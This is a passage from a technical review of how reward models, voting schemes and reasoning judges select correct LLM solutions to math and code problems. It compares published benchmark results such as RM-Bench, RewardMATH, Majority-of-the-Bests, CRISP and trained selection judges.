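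On math, Skywork fails mostly because style outweighs the correctness signal in its scores. Converting each percentage p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), gives a rough measure of the two effects. Skywork's log-odds are 1.95, 0.66 and −0.93. The middle number is the effect of correctness alone, and half the distance between the other two, 1.44, is the effect of style, so style counts about twice as much as correctness. For InternLM2 7B on math, the effect of correctness is 0.93 and the effect of style is only 0.21.

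On code, that same InternLM2 model scored 50.0% when the styles matched, as a model blind to correctness would, even though it does fairly well on math. None of the nearly 40 models in the test scored above 60.5% on code with matched styles. With 228 problems, such a figure can easily be off by three points, so Skywork's 56.9% is only weak evidence that its scores track correctness at all.

Giving correctness its own score didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-4 outputs separate ratings for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness ratings distinguished good answers from bad on safety questions, but the ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on math and code.

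The style effect may partly be a reasonable response to missing content. A short math solution leaves out steps that a detailed one shows, so there is less to check. Solutions sampled from a single solver also differ less in style than these pairs do, so the "same style" column is probably the closest guide to best-of-N with one solver. The other columns matter more for a pool like AceMath's, which mixes eight solvers.

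RM-Bench scores are somewhat related to how well reward models choose among sampled solutions. With Tulu 2 13B as the solver, best-of-N selection using reward models with higher RM-Bench scores improved more over greedy decoding on both HumanEval and MATH.

### How RewardBench's math pairs hid the weakness

A reward model could do well on RewardBench's math pairs just by telling human writing from GPT-4's, because humans wrote the correct solutions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the human solutions consistently had fewer steps.

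Kim, Kang and colleagues built RewardMATH, which has ten model-written solutions per problem, to remove this shortcut (*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024).

To make the two benchmarks comparable, the last column below gives the pairwise accuracy that would produce each RewardMATH result if scores followed the equal bell curves described earlier.

| Reward model | RewardBench math pairs | RewardMATH | Equivalent pairwise accuracy |
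|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 10.0 | 50 |
| ArmoRM (chat) | 98.7 | 20.5 | 64 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (chat) | 96.9 | 22.2 | 66 |
| InternLM2 7B (chat) | 94.9 | 37.3 | 78 |
| Skywork-o1 7B (math, process) | 78.5 | 51.3 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM 72B (math, outcome) | 96.0 | 68.5 | 93 |

ArmoRM's accuracy falls from 98.7% to the equivalent of 64%, while that of the math-trained Qwen2.5-Math-RM falls only from 96% to 93%. So nearly all of Qwen2.5-Math-RM's success on the pairs could have come from judging the math, but most of ArmoRM's advantage over guessing must have come from something else.

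The shortcut also appears in Skywork-o1, a process reward model trained on math, but with the opposite pattern of results. It did worst on the pairs but much better than the chat models on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the model gave the human solutions low scores because they lacked the expected steps.

On RM-Bench, the Skywork chat model gave higher scores to the more detailed answer, but on RewardBench it almost always gave higher scores to the shorter human one, so length alone doesn't explain the shortcut. Half the model's training data was math, and it may have learned what reference solutions usually look like, but neither benchmark tests that explanation.

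However, ArmoRM isn't blind to correctness on these problems. It scored 20.5%, while guessing would rarely score above 13% on 483 problems. The equivalent accuracies also agree fairly well with direct measurements. Skywork's 66% matches its same-style accuracy on RM-Bench math (65.9%) and is close to the 70% that Frick and colleagues measured on pairs from a single solver. For InternLM2 7B, the corresponding figures are 78%, 72% and 73%. Across three differently built tests, these chat reward models show a moderate ability to tell correct math solutions from incorrect ones once the most obvious style cues are gone.

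*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports that, in best-of-N, models with higher RewardMATH scores lost less accuracy as selection became stronger, and that RewardBench scores did not predict this loss. The early chat model OASST made best-of-N worse than a single sample in most of Huang and colleagues' tests. It was among the top models on RewardBench's math pairs but did badly on RewardMATH.

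The new benchmark also contains style cues. Every correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite, while the incorrect ones come from a mix of models, so a reward model biased toward or against GPT-4's writing will score higher or lower than it should.

### Changing the question, the steps or the answer

Changing part of the input can also show what a score depends on. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four math-trained reward models this way. They removed the question, removed half of the steps, or replaced the question with one from another problem, then used the reward model to choose a solution as usual. The table shows average accuracy on four math datasets for two combinations of solver and reward model.

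| What the reward model received | Llama 3.2 1B solver, outcome model, N = 8 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B solver, Skywork-o1 7B, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no choosing) | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 67.4 |
| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 32.6 | 64.5 |
| Full solution with another question | 24.0 | 64.7 |

Removing the question reduced the outcome model's 10.4-point gain by only 3.0 points and had almost no effect on Skywork-o1. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence and do little to check them against the problem.

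The result has a less damaging explanation. Solutions usually restate the numbers and the goal, so a reader can often reconstruct the question from them, and arithmetic and algebra can be checked without the question. The reward model's scores did depend on the question, since giving it the wrong one eliminated the whole gain for the weaker solver and most of it for the stronger one.

In another test, Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the question but not the solution. On GSM8K, this changed the scores more than removing or swapping the question did. They take this as evidence that the models depend on consistent numbers, but new numbers usually make a correct solution wrong, so its score should change a lot. We would need to know whether the scores rose or fell to tell whether they were wrong.

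The scores don't depend only on the final answer. Removing every step and leaving only the boxed answer changed them most. The outcome model still kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points when the second half of each solution, including the answer, was removed. Early steps must therefore contain clues about whether a solution will succeed. Those clues could be either sound reasoning or a resemblance to typical good solutions.

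In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) separated those possibilities somewhat better. They tested Skywork-o1 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose scores run from 0 to 1. They had GPT-4o reword solutions, pad them, or insert false assumptions into the reasoning, and they also paired solutions with unrelated questions.

Rewording and padding changed the scores of most solutions by less than 0.1. Among the errors, a mismatched question usually lowered Skywork-o1's score by about 0.8 but had little effect on most of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores. False assumptions had a smaller effect on Skywork-o1's scores. They lowered some of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores by the full 1.0 and left many others almost unchanged.

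Tiwari and colleagues call such models fluency detectors, but these results don't support so strong a claim. A score based only on fluency would not have dropped from 1 to 0 when GPT-4o inserted an error into otherwise fluent text. The failure on mismatched questions matters little for best-of-N, where every candidate answers the same question. It arises partly because Qwen was trained to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to another problem may not contain one. Qwen also missed many inserted errors, which is a more serious weakness.

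These two process reward models thus show nearly the opposite pattern from the chat models on RM-Bench. Style has little effect on their scores, but errors often don't lower them. Changes in structure may affect these models more than changes in wording. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested process reward models on 4,687 reasoning chains from 1,000 problems, using edits that left correctness unchanged, such as adding redundant steps that restate or recheck earlier ones. The scores were highly sensitive to such edits, and different models failed on different edits.

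*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues), a broader test of general reward models, changed inputs in ways that should not affect which response is better, and the accuracy of some leading models fell significantly below 50%. A model with no signal at all would get about 50%, so a result far below that means the score is following something else that the edit has attached to the worse response.

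*Reward Auditor* (2025) applied five kinds of change to the prompt and five stylistic changes to the response. All ten had statistically significant effects on Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 8B, while only one of the five stylistic changes had a significant effect on the first Skywork model built on the same base. Style therefore still affects the newer model, but these results don't show that it is more biased, because a significant effect can be small and a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose.

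### How far "blindness" is the right word

Skywork-Reward-V2 is also the best evidence that chat reward models need not be blind. Liu and colleagues, its developers, report these averages over RM-Bench's four domains:

| Reward model | Style favors correct | Same style | Style favors incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
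| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with extra relabeled data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The averages combine math and code with other domains, but they set a minimum for each. If four domains average 95.0%, none can be below 80%, even if the other three score 100%. So the Llama 8B version must score at least 80% on both math and code when styles are matched, compared with 65.9% on math and 56.9% on code for the first Skywork model on the same base. By the same reasoning, the version with extra data must score at least 74% on both, even when style favors the wrong answer.

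Some of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The training pairs came from more than 40 public sources and may overlap with RM-Bench, which takes its math and code problems from well-known public sets. The code results on JudgeBench are less impressive. The Llama 8B version chose the correct program in 78.6% of pairs, and the 0.6B version in 59.5%.

In *Best-of-∞*, however, this same Llama 8B version still did slightly worse than a majority vote on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, so reducing the influence of style evidently doesn't close the gap on its own. Even a reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy often fails when correct solutions are rare. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width, it picks the one correct solution among ten only about 40% of the time. Rare overrated solutions can lower that rate further as N grows.

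On math, the 2024 chat reward models preferred the correct solution in roughly two thirds to three quarters of fair comparisons, and the best 2025 models do better, so "blindness" is too strong a word. The gap to the oracle is what one would expect when a weak score has to find a rare correct solution, and style differences among the samples make the choice worse. On code, "blindness" comes close to describing most of the 2024 models, whose accuracy with matched styles was between 50% and 60%. It does not describe the best later models, at least on short, familiar programming problems.

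## Can mixing votes with scores, or a judge that reasons first, close the gap?

Best-of-N can pick a rare wrong answer that the reward model overrates, and a majority vote can pick a common wrong answer. Several methods therefore look for an answer with both a good score and some support among the samples.

Like a plain vote, these methods need final answers that a parser can match, which is harder when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are matrices, sets or piecewise functions. They examined 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of these cases, so the rule-based checker was usually wrong.

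### Weighted voting

Weighted voting adds up the reward scores behind each answer. Wu and colleagues proved that with enough samples it settles on the answer a with the largest value of

P(a) · r̄(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the solver ends with answer a, and r̄(a) is the average score of the solutions that do. A plain vote settles on the answer with the largest P(a).

Suppose a solver gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough samples, a plain vote will pick the wrong answer. A vote weighted by score will pick the correct one if the correct solutions score, on average, more than 1.5 times as high as the solutions with that wrong answer. If the probabilities are 5% and 50%, the correct solutions have to score more than ten times as high, so weighted voting rarely selects a correct answer that the solver seldom finds.

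Wu and colleagues add, informally, that weighted voting has the higher limit if the reward model is "better than random", meaning it scores correct solutions higher on average. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it can fail. Suppose 40% of samples are correct and score 0.6 on average, 35% share one wrong answer and average 0.8, and 25% share another and average 0.1. The reward model is better than random, because correct solutions average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.51. But the first wrong answer gets a weighted total of 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, while the correct answer gets 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the weighted vote picks the wrong answer where a plain vote would pick the correct one.

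In their own experiments, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting. The reward model was a 34-billion-parameter process model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

Weighting votes by chat reward model scores gives mixed results. Li and colleagues used the Llama-based Skywork model to weight the votes of two solvers. For Qwen2.5-3B, weighting raised accuracy on MATH500 from 64% to 67% but did not change it on GSM8K or OlympiadBench. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 57% to 53% and on GSM8K from 91% to 89%, but raised it on OlympiadBench from 16% to 20%.

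*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with three solvers, five sets of 500 questions, and 128 samples to choose from at a time. Weighting votes by ArmoRM's scores beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of solver and question set, and weighting by Skywork-Reward-V2's scores beat it in 13. But weighting by the scores of GRM, a chat reward model with 3 billion parameters, helped in only seven. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the plain vote got 76% to 79% right, while the GRM-weighted vote got only 36% to 55%.

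Best-of-128 with the same GRM scores got 78% to 81% right on that test, so the scores were not the problem. A more likely cause is that Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. If most scores are negative, every extra vote lowers an answer's total, and the least popular answer tends to win. In the eight-sample example from the beginning, subtracting 1 from every score changes the totals to −1.7 for 12, −0.3 for 15, −1.5 for 18 and −0.05 for 20. The weighted vote then returns 20, which only one sample reached.

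### Dropping rare answers before scoring

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, propose using votes only to decide which answers the reward model may choose from:

1. Group the samples by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward score.

In the eight-sample example, a threshold of 20% removes the overrated answer 20, and 15 then has the highest score.

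The method assumes that the reward model can't be badly wrong about a common answer, which follows from its average error. If the mean squared error over the solver's samples is ε², an answer with probability α or more contributes at least α times its own squared error to that average, so its error is at most ε/√α. With ε = 0.1, the score can be off by at most 0.2 for an answer that makes up a quarter of the samples, but by as much as 1 for an answer that makes up 1%.

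Di and colleagues prove that with a suitable threshold and enough samples, the loss from reward errors is at most about √(ε²/p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. Unlike best-of-N's worst-case loss, √(N · ε²), this bound doesn't grow with the number of samples. But the suitable threshold is three quarters of p, and p isn't known in advance. If the threshold is above p, the method usually discards the correct answer.

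They tested the method with Qwen3-4B as the solver, 500 samples per problem and AceMath's math-trained 7B reward model. The table gives their thresholds as the number of samples an answer needed to remain a candidate.

| Answers the reward model could choose from | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.6 | 53.3 |
| At least 2 of 500 samples | 86.0 | 56.7 |
| At least 3 | 86.8 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 86.6 | 56.7 |
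| At least 6 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
| At least 8 | 87.4 | 50.0 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 36.7 |

Di and colleagues gained 2.4 points on MATH500 by discarding answers that appeared only once in 500 samples. This is some of the most direct evidence that rare wrong answers hurt selection by score, although their scoring method exaggerates the effect. They gave each answer the average score of its solutions, so an answer that appeared once kept its full score, while a common answer's best solutions were averaged with its worst. Their version of best-of-N therefore favors rare answers more than the usual one does.

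The method gained at most one point (five problems) over the majority vote on MATH500. On AIME, the reward model was far better than the vote even without a threshold, and adding one changed the result by only one problem in either direction.

Di and colleagues repeated the experiment with InternLM2's chat reward model and reported the same overall conclusion. They show those results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much a chat reward model gained over the vote.

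### Holding best-of-N many times and counting the winners

Rakhsha and colleagues propose Majority-of-the-Bests, which needs no threshold. The method draws m samples at random from the N, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the answer it recorded most often. This requires no extra runs of the solver or reward model, because every draw reuses the same samples and scores.

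The winning frequencies also have an exact formula. If the samples are ranked by score with the best at rank 1, the sample at rank i wins a draw with probability

((N − i + 1)/N)^m − ((N − i)/N)^m

This is the chance that the draw contains no better sample, minus the chance that it contains neither a better sample nor this one. For the eight-sample example, the formula gives these winning frequencies:

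| Draw size m | Answer 12 | Answer 15 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 15% | 43% | under 1% | 41% |
| 8 | 2% | 32% | under 1% | 66% |

With m = 1, the method is a plain majority vote and returns 12. With m = 8, it returns the same answer as best-of-N, because the top sample appears in about two thirds of the draws and wins whenever it appears. For values of m in between, it returns the correct answer. The frequencies depend only on how the scores rank the samples, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, and the method can't have the problem that GRM has with weighted voting.

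Rakhsha and colleagues choose m by one of two rules. The first sets m to the square root of N. The second starts from m = N, shrinks it by a quarter at a time, and stops where the winning frequencies change least. Both rules came close to the best m in their tests.

The method assumes that the correct answer is the most frequent winner of best-of-m, even if it wins less than half the time. This often holds when best-of-N is unreliable. With Qwen2.5-3B and ArmoRM, best-of-64 had between a 10% and 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 math problems. On one of them, a single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N stayed below 80% however large N was.

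Majority-of-the-Bests also does much better than best-of-100 in the earlier three-score example, where 2% of samples are wrong but overrated and best-of-100 is right only 13% of the time. Best-of-10 is right 81% of the time, so with N = 100 and m = 10 it returns the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. But m grows with N under the square-root rule, and best-of-m is wrong more often than right once m reaches 35, at about 1,200 samples. The method then fails too if the overrated solutions all share one answer, though it keeps working for longer if their answers differ, as rare wrong answers often do.

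The table gives average accuracy over the three solvers (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) with 128 samples. The MMLU-Pro columns cover only that benchmark's math questions.

| Chat reward model | Method | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 60.0 | 59.5 | 83.0 |
| ArmoRM | Best-of-128 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 85.7 |
| ArmoRM | Weighted vote | 61.3 | 61.8 | 83.5 |
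| ArmoRM | Majority-of-the-Bests | 62.5 | 66.0 | 86.3 |
| GRM | Best-of-128 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 83.1 |
| GRM | Weighted vote | 62.4 | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| GRM | Majority-of-the-Bests | 63.9 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Best-of-128 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 82.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Weighted vote | 63.9 | 66.4 | 83.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Majority-of-the-Bests | 64.4 | 65.9 | 84.9 |

Rakhsha and colleagues emphasize that their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups with ArmoRM and GRM, though that count appears to include two exact ties. More strikingly, it beat the majority vote in all 30 of those setups and in all 15 with Skywork-Reward-V2, by several points in most of them. Chat reward models that lose to a vote on MATH500 when they choose alone can evidently still improve it. Such consistent gains suggest that their scores carry information about correctness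 beyond what the vote counts already show.

The choice of chat reward model hardly matters once the method includes votes. Majority-of-the-Bests' averages with the three reward models are within two points of one another on every dataset. Skywork-Reward-V2 does much better than ArmoRM on benchmarks of paired answers, but that advantage nearly disappears here. With Skywork-Reward-V2's scores, ordinary weighted voting does about as well as Majority-of-the-Bests.

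The reported standard errors, about one point per result, are probably too small, because they treat four runs on the same 500 questions as 2,000 independent trials. Rakhsha and colleagues also don't report coverage, so their results show a gain over majority voting but not how much of the gap to the oracle remains.

### Sampling again from promising beginnings

The methods above work on a fixed set of samples. CRISP, which Li and colleagues designed after studying where reward models fail, also changes what the solver writes next. It works in rounds:

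1. The solver writes a batch of complete solutions.
2. CRISP groups them by final answer, rescales the reward scores and adds them up within each group.
3. If every solution has the same answer, it stops and returns that answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the first steps of high-scoring solutions from the leading groups, and the solver completes those beginnings in the next round.

Adding up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer gives rare answers less influence. Stopping early protects easy problems, where the reward model can only do harm. Reusing the beginnings of solutions makes the samples less varied.

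The results below are percentages of problems solved.

| Solver | Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted vote, Skywork | CRISP, Skywork | CRISP, process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 83 | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | 31 | 31 | 36 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 91 | 89 | 89 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 67 |
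| Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 16 | 20 | 18 | 26 |

With the chat reward model, CRISP beat the vote by five to eight points for Qwen but fell eight points below it for Llama on MATH500. CRISP did even worse there than weighting the original votes by the same model's scores. A bad score probably does more damage in CRISP because it can misdirect a whole round of sampling. With the process reward model Skywork-o1, CRISP beat the vote in every row.

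CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-N on MATH problems (11,535 against 11,550) and little more than half as many on GSM8K, because it often stopped early. It took about 1.6 times as long as best-of-N on both, since each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Combining many weak scorers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) replaces the single reward model with many weak reward models and language-model judges. Its method, Weaver, combines their outputs and gives more weight to those it estimates to be reliable.

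How often scorers agree can show how reliable they are, even without answer labels. Suppose three judges mark solutions right or wrong, make their errors independently, and are each as accurate on right solutions as on wrong ones. If judge i is correct with probability qᵢ, let sᵢ = 2qᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2. If all three do better than guessing, their three pairwise agreement rates determine all three values of s. For example, judges who are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of solutions, and no other set of better-than-guessing accuracies produces those rates.

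A method based on agreement between reward models is weak when their errors are not independent. If several models all prefer long, detailed solutions, they will agree for a reason unrelated to correctness, and the method will overrate those models. This is a realistic concern because reward models often share base models and training data.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* fits curves to accuracy as the number of samples grows. On college-level multiple-choice questions, with models of 8 billion parameters, the fitted limits are 72% for majority voting, 84% for Weaver and 99% for coverage. If those limits were right, Weaver would close a little under half of the gap between majority voting and coverage. But they are extrapolations and can be far off. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the fitted limit for majority voting is 100%, which would require the solver's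 most common answer to be right on every question. Weaver's limit there is 69%, slightly below the 72% for a simple combination of the same kind of scorers.

### Judges that answer at once

Unlike a typical chat reward model, a generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score. DeepSeek-GRM, for instance, writes principles for judging the question and a critique of the replies before it scores them. It is unrelated to the GRM above, which outputs only a score. In principle, a generative reward model can redo a calculation or test a program on an example, and it can do more of these checks by writing more.

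The simplest approach is to have a model judge its own solutions. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) sampled eight solutions to each of 150 problems per dataset from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. He then asked the same model to pick the best of the eight and compared its choice with a majority vote over them.

| Model | Dataset | Average sample | Model's choice | Majority vote | Choice minus vote (95% interval) |
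|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B | MATH500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B | MATH500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Mirzaei's description of the loss as shrinking steadily with model size holds on GSM8K but not on MATH500, where the loss grew from 11 points to 17 before falling to 1 point. Except for the 7B model on MATH500, the models chose solutions that were hardly better than an average sample. The smallest model picked whichever solution came first about three quarters of the time.

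The near tie at 7B is weaker evidence for judging than it looks, because larger models chose the majority answer more often. A judge that always chose that answer would tie with the vote without adding anything.

Best-of-8 with self-judging generated almost exactly as many tokens as eight ordinary samples. On GSM8K with the 1.5B model, for example, it generated 2,369, compared with about 2,375. The judges must therefore have named their choice with little or no written reasoning, which may explain why they did so badly. Mirzaei's result is strong evidence against asking a small model for a quick verdict, but it provides little evidence about judges that reason first.

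### Judges that reason first

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that reason before they choose. The judge reads the problem and all the candidate solutions, analyzes them in writing, and ends with the number of the one it judges best. Unlike a reward model that scores solutions one at a time, it can compare them directly.

A judge with 1.7 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever it chose a correct solution. The math version trained on 37,000 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time. Each exercise contained 2 to 16 of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, with at least one correct and no more than half correct, so the judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the most common answer. A second judge trained in the same way on programming problems, where unit tests determined which solutions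 were correct.

Every method in the table chooses from eight solutions. The math figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (another competition), and the code figures are for LiveCodeBench.

| Chooser | Math, 1.7B solver | Math, 4B solver | Math, 8B solver | Code, 1.7B solver | Code, 4B solver | Code, 8B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 36.1 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 33.5 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
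| Majority vote | 47.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | none | none | none |
| 1.7B judge, untrained | 37.9 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.7B judge, trained on math | 51.8 | 69.9 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| 1.7B judge, trained on code | 42.6 | 64.2 | 67.6 | 36.8 | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| 8B judge, untrained | 53.3 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 41.2 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 61.1 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 45.6 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

Before training on math, the small judge scored four to nine points below the vote, even though it reasoned in writing. After training, it beat the vote for all three solvers and closed 25% to 43% of the gap between the vote and the oracle. Its training included only the 1.7B solver's solutions, so its skill carried over to stronger solvers, which was not true of some math-trained reward models.

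Most of the lead comes from HMMT, where it was 5 to 11 points. On the two AIME exams it was two points or less, which is within the noise for exams of 30 problems. Voting also helped least on HMMT. For the 1.7B solver, a vote over eight samples scored 25%, the same as a single attempt.

The gains on code were small. The code-trained judge closed 28% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle for the 1.7B solver, but only about 6% for the other two. The math-trained judge did about as well on code. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest the gains were small because unit tests give noisier training labels than math answers do, and because judging a program requires thinking through edge cases and running time as well as the main idea. They didn't compare the judges with any method that runs the programs, so the results don't show whether a reasoning judge can replace generated tests or add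 to them.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that a judge trained on the current solver's own outputs did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger judge without that training. They used the judges to train solvers, not to choose among samples, but the result fits the evidence that judging has to be learned. They also built ParaGator, which trains a solver to write varied solutions and then select or compose a final answer from them. They report that it outperforms earlier methods of this kind. Because ParaGator changes both the samples and how the final answer is produced from them, its lead can't be attributed to better selection alone.

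### What a fair comparison holds equal

Counting votes takes almost no compute, but a reasoning judge may write thousands of tokens, so the vote should get extra samples that use the same amount of compute. The compute needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the model's size. If an 8B judge writes as much as one solution, it uses as much compute as nearly five more attempts by a 1.7B solver, so its choice from eight samples should be compared with a vote over about 13.

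Those extra votes might be enough to erase the trained judge's small lead on AIME, but probably not its lead on HMMT. In Mirzaei's experiments, going from 8 to 16 samples raised voting accuracy by between 0.1 and about 3 points. The trained judge is also small, so its reasoning takes far less compute than an 8B judge's.

The tokens a judge reads also take compute. In Mirzaei's setup, self-judging read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, because the judge had to read all eight solutions, while voting read only 0.22 to 0.37. When he counted these tokens, the judge fell further behind in the settings where it had already been clearly behind.

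If the judge is larger than the solver, the comparison should also include letting the judge solve the problems itself. In Toshniwal and colleagues' results, an 8B model choosing among a 1.7B solver's eight attempts got 53.3% of the math problems right. An 8B model of the same family got 61.9% with a single attempt of its own, slightly more than a perfect chooser would have got from the smaller solver's attempts. The difference was larger on code, where choosing got 41.2% and solving got 55.8%. A large judge is therefore worth testing mainly on solutions by a solver about as strong as itself.

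The largest judge used to choose solutions in the Mirzaei and Toshniwal studies had 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show how much of the remaining gap a leading 2026 model would close, or whether it would still beat a vote given the same budget.
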